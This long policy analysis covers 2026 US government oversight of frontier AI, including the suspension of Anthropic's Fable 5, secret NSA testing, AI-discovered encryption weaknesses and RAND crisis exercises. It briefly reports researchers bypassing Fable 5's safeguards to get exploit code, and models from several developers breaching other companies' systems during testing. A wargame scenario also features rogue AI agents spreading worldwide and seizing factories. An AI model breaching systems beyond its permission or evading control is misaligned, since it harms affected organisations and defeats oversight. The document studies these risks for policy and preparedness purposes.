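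Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the danger. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on older and weaker models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had reason to play down the problem, but it named the models, so the government could repeat the comparison.

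US officials and the British AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Together with private testers and Anthropic's staff, they spent thousands of hours without finding a "universal" jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic still faced a recall three days after release. Companies might reasonably question what they gain from early testing if one narrow flaw can still take a model off the market.

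The directive also cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, although the agency may have kept earlier versions, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but interrupted harmless programming work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

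Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Approving a model implies the authority to license it, which Trump had disclaimed in section 3(c) four weeks earlier.

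### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after showing it to officials for about a month. At the government's request, it started with a small group of partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the group included about 20 companies and that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" their participation with the government. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to vet individual customers.

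Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented its restraint, unlike Anthropic's, as voluntary. But OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's best models, so it had good reason to think that refusing could hurt its business. It also publicly objected to making this kind of review "the long-term default", because the review kept the best tools from network defenders and others. The restrictions soon ended, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

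### A framework that only participants can read

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Officials did not plan to publish it, and only participating companies would see the details, according to three sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

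Trump had classified the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents anyway.

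The order makes early access subject to "use" requirements, which have not been published. They could stop the NSA from doing anything with an unreleased model except testing it. Without such a limit, the agency could spend the 30 days using the model to look for ways into foreign networks before the defenders of hospitals and banks had it. Outsiders also do not know whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. Axios asked the European Union, which declined to comment, and Britain, which did not reply.

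Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release the framework publicly "baffling". *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his complaint that "secret, voluntary rules" should not govern so important a technology. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, objected that the public would not know which companies were covered, how officials judged them or who got early access. Smaller developers also have a commercial worry, because a company that has not seen the terms cannot easily decide whether to take part, while its larger competitors can plan their releases around them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) cites critics who feared that the government might quietly be deciding who gets a head start.

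A Semafor columnist offered a less sinister explanation, that the government has little to hide yet because testing is so immature. This is plausible, since Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* expected the framework to mirror tests that officials were already running. Immaturity is still a poor argument for secrecy, because outside researchers could help improve the tests if they could read about them.

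### Models outside the programme

In August the White House told the main developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The exclusion makes practical sense because a developer about to publish its weights cannot limit the model to trusted partners for long, and the government can test the weights as soon as they appear. But nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release would matter most for these models. Chinese open-weight models were already starting to approach the hacking ability of the leading American ones, according to Nextgov. Their developers would have had little reason to join an NSA programme anyway.

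Kosiba, the NSA deputy director, said he wants access to "all the models". Defense One noted that he did not name any participating company or disclose whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. His remark therefore does not show how much access the agency already has.

Testing shortly before release also comes too late for some accidents. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic then reported three similar incidents with its own models. In August Meta reported that its Muse Spark 1.1 had breached another company's systems during safety testing, according to Nolan. A model that can do this during its developer's own testing may cause harm weeks before any 30-day period begins.

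### The NSA or CAISI?

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing reports on its reviews of AI models while the government carried out the executive order. Gizmodo describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. The Senate letter that Ted Budd's office published in June argued for openness on the grounds that published findings help later researchers and the whole field.

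The argument for having the NSA test models is that it can make hacking tests more realistic. Public puzzles cannot show whether a model could get through a well-defended military network. The NSA has hacking experience and knows of software flaws that it has found and kept secret. It could hide one of those flaws among a model's tasks and see whether the model discovered it. CAISI could not publish such a test without revealing the flaw. Keeping tests secret also makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the questions or adjust it to score just below the threshold.

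*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) went further in December, describing the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models. That seems too strong. In June, CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards to see whether a user could trick the model into helping with an attack. This work takes patience and cunning more than secret intelligence. CAISI also covers biological and chemical risks, which the NSA's benchmark leaves out. A sensible division would give the NSA the tests that require secret information and let CAISI publish the rest, much as President Biden's 2024 memorandum separated classified from unclassified testing.

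Koopman's other complaint, that a company cannot see or contest the NSA's benchmark, is harder to answer. Suppose the benchmark has 50 tasks and the threshold is 60 percent, and Larkfield-5 completes 31 tasks, or 62 percent. If the scoring software had wrongly passed the model on two of them, its real score would be 58 percent and it would not be covered. Larkfield's engineers might find the mistake in an afternoon if they could see the tasks, but the order gives them no right to see anything. Even with perfect scoring, a test of 50 tasks has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

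The label imposes no duty by itself, and it might help sales, because Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. A mistake might therefore do little harm unless an official wanted to restrict the model under export law. A secret NSA finding would be very useful to that official, and the company would have trouble rebutting it. The government could reduce this problem without publishing its tests by letting engineers with security clearances, whom Anthropic and OpenAI already have, check disputed results in a secure room.

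### The report of rejected models

On 6 December, VandeHei reported in Axios that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", but did not name the models, the companies, his sources for the claim or the law officials had used.

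Part of this may refer to events that were already public, since the government had pulled back Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and limited the launch of GPT-5.6. Rejecting a model before release would be a bigger step, and there is no public confirmation that it has happened. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) ties the NSA's 8 December denial to the reports about encryption research, so it does not settle whether officials have rejected any models.

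VandeHei's claim is credible mainly because officials would not need formal power to reject a model. After June, every developer knew that the Commerce Department could shut down a model within hours of sending a letter. A company that heard privately that the NSA was unhappy might well withdraw its model and call the decision its own. It might also keep the matter quiet to avoid alarming customers.

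### Proposals for a legal power to block releases

On the day it switched off Fable 5, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to stop unsafe models through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law would give companies a decision they could appeal, unlike a phone call from an official.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed compulsory testing in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department, rather than at the NSA or CAISI, before releasing them. Developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Some of the Energy Department's testing would also be classified, so developers would still need a way to challenge results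 they could not fully see.

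## The encryption findings of 2026 and the request to pause research

In autumn 2026, according to several press reports, the NSA asked the leading AI companies to stop research that might break encryption. The companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The request goes further than testing a model before release, because it limits what a company may try to learn with its own model.

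### How public-key encryption works

Two computers need a shared secret key before they can exchange encrypted messages, and they usually have to agree on it over a connection that others can tap. Public-key cryptography lets them do this without revealing the key, by using calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard to reverse.

Suppose Ann and Ben openly agree on the numbers 3 and 17. Ann secretly picks 6, works out 3 to the power of 6, which is 729, divides by 17 and sends Ben the remainder, 15. Ben secretly picks 7 and sends Ann 11, which he gets in the same way. Ann then raises 11 to the power of 6, and Ben raises 15 to the power of 7. Both divide the result by 17 and get a remainder of 8, which is their key. An eavesdropper knows 3, 17, 15 and 11, but has to work out which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 15. Mathematicians call this the discrete logarithm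 problem. Here the eavesdropper needs at most 16 guesses, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, guessing is hopeless.

Elliptic-curve cryptography uses the same idea but combines points on a curve instead of multiplying numbers, which allows much shorter keys. Two widely used curves, P-256 and Curve25519, use numbers about 256 bits long. RSA, an older system, depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. People trust the systems because decades of attempts to break them have failed, so one new idea could weaken them without new hardware.

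Cryptographers can call a curve "broken" even if the attack is too slow to use. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes roughly 2^128 steps, which would take 10,000 machines, each doing a billion steps a second, about a billion billion years. If a new method cut the work to 2^110 steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the attack would still take four trillion years on the same machines, compared with three weeks if the method cut it to 2^64 steps.

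### Post-quantum encryption and old messages

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could quickly solve both the factoring and discrete logarithm problems. No publicly known machine can yet break real keys this way. Post-quantum encryption runs on ordinary computers but relies on other problems, for which nobody knows a fast quantum method. NIST, the US standards institute, published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a piece of software. Both depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

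A spy can record encrypted messages now and wait for a way to read them. The NSA (2026) warned on 2 December that adversaries were already doing this. For example, a foreign service might have recorded an embassy's connection in 2019, including the public numbers the two computers exchanged. If somebody finds a fast attack in 2028, the service can compute the key from those numbers and read the messages. Moving the embassy to ML-KEM in 2027 would protect only its later messages, and exposing an informant's name can be dangerous even decades later.

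A broken signature algorithm puts past data at less risk than broken encryption does, but it can be harder to replace. Some devices check software updates with an algorithm built into the hardware, so if that algorithm is broken, the owner may have to buy a new device.

### What the companies found

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so they are not programming errors that a patch could correct. The companies said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

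Most of the clues point to 256-bit elliptic curves. The NSA told operators who could not yet use post-quantum encryption to choose the strongest options on an older list, which contains RSA and a larger curve, P-384, but not P-256. Valsorda (2026), who maintains the cryptography library for the programming language Go, inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier then said a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. But *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) notes that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its list in 2015, and that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi considered its absence weak evidence of a new attack.

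Reports conflict on whether RSA is affected. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, cites the Financial Times as reporting that it was not. Nobody has published a figure for how much easier an attack has become. VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. It is unclear whether they would need that power to run a known attack or to have their models search for a better one.

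Anthropic had added to the confusion on 30 November by publishing papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which independent cryptographers judged impractical. The companies said Anthropic's papers were unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. NIST (2026) assessed the results Anthropic had reported and remained confident in its standards. Soghoian observes that NIST's assurance appears to cover only the published papers. The public has only the companies' word that the secret findings do not affect the new standards.

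### From private talks to a public denial

Much of the account of the pause comes from VandeHei and a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, that Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June | Trump signs Executive Order 14412 to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption | Official |
| Summer | The administration and the main developers begin private talks about AI and encryption | Anonymous |
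| October | Anthropic puts its AI cryptography research on hold | Anonymous (one source) |
| November | Google brings similar research almost to a standstill | Anonymous |
| 30 November | The Information reports that OpenAI's research chief told staff to avoid mathematics that might break encryption | Press report |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes its lattice papers | Company |
| 2 December | The NSA urges an immediate move to post-quantum encryption; with two other agencies, it confirms that AI companies have disclosed discoveries | Official |
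| 2 December | Eight technology companies support the advice | Company |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused at the NSA's behest | Press report |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic describe their findings | Company |
| 6 December | Axios and Reuters report that officials asked for a pause; Reuters adds that the NSA is considering new rules | Anonymous |
| 8 December | The NSA replies that it is "not slowing down advances in technology" | Official |

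The findings are much better established than the request to pause research. In their statement of 2 December, the NSA, the civilian cyber agency CISA and the White House cyber office confirmed that the companies had disclosed discoveries about encryption now in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery, according to a report in The Register quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

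Officials probably did ask for a pause, though none has confirmed it. Several outlets reported the request, and DiMolfetta noted that the NSA's reply left the question open. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to confirming the request when he said on a podcast that code-breaking research was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide how the work proceeded and who saw the results. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied.

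The pause may cover a lot of mathematics. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, reportedly warned staff about factoring, discrete logarithms, lattices and Boolean satisfiability. Boolean satisfiability is the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a set of conditions, and engineers use methods for solving it to check computer chip designs.

The rules under consideration would last longer than a pause. Reuters' sources said people in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and companies might have to limit customers' ability to find weaknesses. The NSA might also see any significant code-breaking result first. Anthropic and OpenAI are already adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

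### Did the companies have to agree?

Nobody has produced a legal order to back the request, and an NSA official cannot make research illegal just by asking a company to stop. Geo News reports that Reuters could not determine whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them, or which agency would enforce them.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is poorly suited to pausing encryption research. It lets the government withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if disclosure would harm national security. A person who knowingly breaks such an order can face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. But the Act applies only when someone files for a patent, and a company with a secret attack on encryption has no need to file. Patents also generally do not cover pure mathematics, and the Act restricts disclosure rather than research.

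Classification has a similar gap. Under long-standing presidential rules, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A theorem that a company finds with its own model and money does not meet that test, although one found under a classified contract might. Under the Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, nuclear weapon design information can be secret from the moment somebody thinks of it.

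Export controls could have more effect, as the shutdown of two Anthropic models in June had shown. The Commerce Department may restrict the sharing of some unpublished technology with foreigners, including a company's own foreign employees. On 5 December, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, gave the companies another reason to cooperate by reminding them of their promises in September's White House accord.

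### The NSA and academic cryptographers

The NSA had almost no competition in cryptography until the 1970s, when university researchers began to publish their own methods. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the electrical engineers' professional body that presenting cryptography papers at a conference might break arms export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own. At the conference that October, Martin Hellman of Stanford, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, presented two students' work himself to spare them the legal risk.

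George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. In April 1978 he received a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act, at the NSA's request. He could not publish the design or discuss it freely with colleagues. The university's chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months. Inventors in Seattle who had designed a voice scrambler received a similar order that spring, which the government did not withdraw until October.

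In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that requiring scientists to get a licence before sharing their own ideas on cryptography would violate the First Amendment. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, looked for a compromise instead. In February 1981 a study group of academics and officials proposed that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes and an advisory committee would consider disputes, but authors could still publish what they liked. Davida, a member of the group, wrote a dissent. Some researchers submitted papers, but the arrangement faded over the following years.

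IBM, however, did keep a similar secret for the NSA. In the 1970s, while designing an encryption standard for the US government, its researchers discovered a powerful method of attack, later called differential cryptanalysis. They made the standard resistant to it and, after discussions with the NSA, told nobody else. The method stayed secret for some 16 years, until two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it in about 1990. Users of the American standard were safe from the attack, but other designers did not know to guard against it, and FEAL, a Japanese cipher of the 1980s, proved badly vulnerable.

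The government was less successful in the 1990s, when it treated strong encryption software as a munition. According to int08h, the engineer Phil Karn could export a cryptography book but needed a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk. The government eased the rules in 2000.

In 1978 the NSA had to deal with researchers at many universities, most of whom had tenure and sold nothing to the Pentagon. Today it can reach much of the leading American work by contacting three companies. All three have agreed contracts with the Pentagon, and Anthropic has spent most of the year in court over what happened after it refused the Pentagon's terms. The companies also control tools that other researchers use. If OpenAI trains its models to refuse questions about factoring, university researchers lose the models' help without receiving an order they could challenge.

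Public protest is harder too. Davida's chancellor could take up his case, but a company's employees have usually signed confidentiality agreements. Outside cryptographers who know about the findings are sworn to secrecy, as Soghoian understands it, and risk losing access to more information if they talk.

Foreign researchers may have the most to lose. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and be forbidden to read it. Something similar happened in 1987, when the US Army obtained a secrecy order on an invention by three Israeli researchers, including Shamir, who had already lectured on it in several countries. The government withdrew the order within days.

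In one respect the NSA has a better case than it had in 1978. Davida had designed a new encryption method, and keeping it secret mainly helped people who wanted to read other people's messages. The 2026 findings concern encryption that billions of people already use, so publishing an attack before they can replace it could do serious harm.

### Arguments over the pause

A pause gives people time to replace their encryption before anyone develops a better attack. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years and expect to finish in the first half of 2027. Google's Chrome browser plans to stop trusting certain P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, according to int08h. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that national security systems have a deadline of 1 January. A pause also leaves less for spies to steal, which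 matters because a proof may fit in a short file. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might take the companies' work and build on it.

Rivals may be able to find the weaknesses without stealing anything. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third with similar models could do so too. One of Reuters' sources noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. On that estimate, if an American model first made a discovery in September, a Chinese laboratory might be able to repeat it in December, about six months before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their migration. The estimate concerns general ability, so it is only a rough guide to when a laboratory will make a particular mathematical discovery. Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to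 maintain a monopoly over math." He is surely right in the long run, but a short pause could still help if it delayed the next attack until the most important systems had migrated.

The pause may also stop useful tests of the replacement. Chen's reported list included lattices, which ML-KEM is based on, and if ML-KEM has a hidden weakness, researchers should try to find it before the whole internet depends on the standard. Valsorda took some comfort from Anthropic's lattice papers because they showed that the companies were attacking the new standards and had found nothing practical. A long pause would remove that reassurance. The companies made a related argument in their joint statement, that people come to trust cryptographic systems after repeated attempts to break them fail.

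Secrecy about the existing findings is a separate problem, because it makes it hard for organisations to decide what to fix first. A hospital might have 2,000 infusion pumps that use P-256 and a patient database that uses RSA. If only 256-bit curves are weaker, the hospital should deal with the pumps first and can take longer over the database. If both are affected, it may have to pay for both at once. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used on websites. That guidance helps a little, but a hospital administrator should not have to infer a threat from an advisory written for military networks. Soghoian also worries that frightened organisations will rush the change and cause outages.

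The NSA's conflict of interest matters here too, because weak encryption makes its spying easier. The agency put a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method of generating random numbers (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). Wang suspects it has known of the elliptic-curve weakness since 2015 or earlier, partly because it dropped P-256 that year. This is speculation, and the agency might have dropped P-256 simply to get a larger margin of safety. But a rule giving the NSA the first look at new attacks would let it use them against foreign targets while ordinary users waited for a warning.

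In December the agency urged people to adopt encryption that the new findings do not affect, and VandeHei reported that it issued the warning sooner than even the companies expected. If the agency had cared only about espionage, it would more likely have stayed quiet, though the secret was already losing its value because two companies knew it.

The government could meet most of these objections without publishing an attack. It could name the affected algorithms, let the companies keep testing the post-quantum standards, and set a date on which the pause ends unless officials justify an extension. NIST, which does not intercept communications, could receive new findings at the same time as the NSA and also have a say in when to warn the public.

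## Crisis exercises on a sudden advance in AI

Officials and AI companies had months to discuss the encryption findings before the public heard of them. They might have only days if a company discovered that its newest model could do most of its researchers' work, or that copies of the model were running on other people's computers. Governments and companies can prepare with a tabletop exercise, a discussion game in which people play officials and decide how to respond to an invented crisis.

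### What agencies have made public

Defence and intelligence agencies have published very little about any exercises of their own on a sudden advance in AI. Almost all public accounts come from research institutes, which invite officials to play and then write up the results. The agencies may well hold such exercises in secret. In 1983 the Pentagon ran Proud Prophet, a war game against the Soviet Union that ended in a nuclear exchange, and the public learned little about it for decades.

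The government exercises that are public cover related problems, not a sudden advance in AI. In the Pentagon's Global Information Dominance Experiments, commanders test AI as a tool for sharing data and making decisions faster. Inverted Rook, a wargame covered in a RAND report for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, simulated attacks on infrastructure, according to The Sociable's *The US is unprepared for attacks on critical infrastructure*.

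A civilian agency, CISA, came closer in June 2024, when it brought more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies, including OpenAI, to a Microsoft office in Virginia to practise for a security incident involving an AI system. After a second exercise, it published a playbook in January 2025 on how companies and the government could share information about such incidents. The playbook is voluntary, and because it covers attacks on AI systems already in use, it would be of limited help if a model suddenly became far more capable than anyone expected.

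*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have also been privately working through the public revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI confirmed that its teams conduct "preparedness exercises" but said it did not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

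Much of the planning Curi describes is political. The executives want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster by educating members of Congress now. That may be sensible for the companies, but it would not help an official find the engineer who could disconnect a runaway model.

### How RAND's "Day After AGI" exercise works

RAND, the research organisation behind the five security levels for model weights, has published the most detailed results from such exercises. It adapted an older format, "The Day After ...", which it first used to study nuclear proliferation. In the 1990s it used the format for an information warfare crisis during a fictional conflict between Iran and the United States. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six runs of that exercise, in which people from the telecommunications and computer industries took part alongside senior national security officials.

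The AI version takes two hours and requires no preparation. Usually, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on security crises, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

In the first round, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. The players ask questions, argue about what the government should try to achieve, and consider courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared. The second round brings new information, which usually makes matters worse, and the players reconsider their earlier decisions. They have to recommend a course of action to the President. In some runs, they also consider what the government could have done earlier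 to prevent the crisis.

Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts search the notes for the judgments on which decisions depended, the capabilities that players wished they had, and the prepared plans, or "playbooks", that they needed and could not find. The reasoning is that governments will probably deal with AGI mainly by reacting to one crisis after another rather than by making policy in advance, and that they can at least prepare for those crises.

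By October 2025, RAND had conducted 52 runs using nine scenarios. Rich Girven, who works on the project, put the total at more than 1,400 player hours, which comes to 13 or 14 players in a typical run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, a later web page, lists "hundreds" of simulations.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a crisis exercise based on the Two Moonshots scenario. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American company asks the government for direct support, claiming that its own model has just reached AGI.

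The players first had to decide how much to believe these claims. They wanted the government to be able to assess for itself how advanced any model was, at home or in China. The company in the scenario knows its model best, but it also has the most to gain if officials believe its claims.

The players then debated what was holding the American companies back. Many favoured more investment and looser energy rules, and players also saw a chance to give the companies sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about what China would gain by getting there first. Those who expected the winner to gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, which would have meant "short-circuiting" the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about threats to humanity were willing to give up part of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

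The government has since acquired some of the missing expertise, but the NSA's secret benchmark measures only hacking ability. If a company announced that it had built AGI, the company would probably still be the main source of evidence for the claim.

### Robot Insurgency

The Robot Insurgency scenario opens with a huge cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are happening in other countries, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents acting on their own. The agents do not communicate, have spread through computer systems around the world, and have begun to take over factories.

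*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group was all officials, while another had only one among its 12 players.

In every run, the players' preferred response depended on who they thought had attacked. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first round could ruin the best response in the second.

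They therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. After learning that the attackers were AI agents, every group wanted to strike back but was unsure how. Ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

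Some basic preparations were missing. Players in one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that any response depended on. Other players could not agree on what to tell the public. Some thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared the public would smash equipment needed for the recovery. Every group wanted a channel for discussing a rogue AI with China to be in place before such an AI emerged.

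### Viral Uplift and the other scenarios

In the Viral Uplift scenario, a virus that someone designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants.

Those players disagreed about whether AI had changed biological weapons fundamentally or just made existing methods more effective. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people trying to misuse them. Restricting models would mean asking developers to refuse some questions from biologists, which could slow medical research. Pursuing those people would avoid this, but it works only if intelligence agencies can find them in time.

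The players ranked better surveillance for new diseases, with early warning of outbreaks, above every other capability. This surveillance needs almost nothing from the AI companies. Testing waste water for unfamiliar viruses, for example, is useful whether a virus came from an AI-assisted weapons programme, an ordinary laboratory or an animal.

Girven also mentions a scenario called Cyber Surprise, but RAND had not published a report on it as of October 2025. The largest set of published results concerns economic trouble. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games that RAND held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. The report's main conclusion is that the disruption "could outpace every tool the government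 currently has to respond". That is a strong claim to base on games, though jobs vanishing within months would strain any benefit system designed for ordinary recessions.

### Whom to call and what to order

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players wanted to shut down infected machines but did not know how. They had no list of the robots and control systems in use around the country and did not know which were most vulnerable. Many of the machines might have come from foreign manufacturers. Players were also unsure how the government should coordinate with the companies, or whether a shutdown switch would still work after an AI had taken over the machine. Some suggested that the switch would have to be physically built in. Two groups discussed requiring switches in many networked products and raised concerns about security and civil rights.

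The players had a similar problem with expertise. To understand the rogue agents, they needed people who could capture a copy of one and study it quickly, and many noted that most such people worked for private companies. They discussed building a team inside the government or making a standing arrangement to borrow the companies' experts, but settled on neither.

RAND's summary of the players in these four runs has no category for company employees, so the players were discussing what companies might do without anyone present who could tell them. A chief executive might have offered engineers within the hour, or first asked for a court order and legal protection. RAND has included people from industry elsewhere in the series, and including them here would make this scenario a better test of cooperation.

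Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced the same dependence on a developer in exercises that RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, created in 2026. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions, each with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had received public money, for large-scale cyberattacks.

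The officials could not test the model reliably, so they had to depend on the developer's own risk assessment. Acting against the company would also have meant admitting that their government had backed the wrong project. They concluded that public funding and purchasing contracts could give governments a way to demand more information.

In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards. Pressuring the first company now did little good, because criminals could run the other model themselves. The officials had also spent a long time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand, such as holding an emergency meeting if a certain number of hospitals lost the use of their computers on the same day.

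A roundtable, rather than an exercise, produced similar complaints. In September 2025 about 80 people from government, companies and research institutes met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that the US government had not yet developed robust contingency plans for AI that created dangers across whole systems. The organisation proposed more wargames, a trusted way for developers to report incidents, and a coordinating centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.

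Two real events in 2026 suggest that officials now know better whom to call, at least at the leading American companies. The NSA received the encryption findings from the companies and, by most accounts, persuaded some of them to pause their research. In June the Commerce Department also found that it could act through export controls, which shut down two Anthropic models, although parts of the NSA lost access as well. Players in Robot Insurgency had worried about this kind of side effect and asked for estimates of the wider harm that emergency measures would do.

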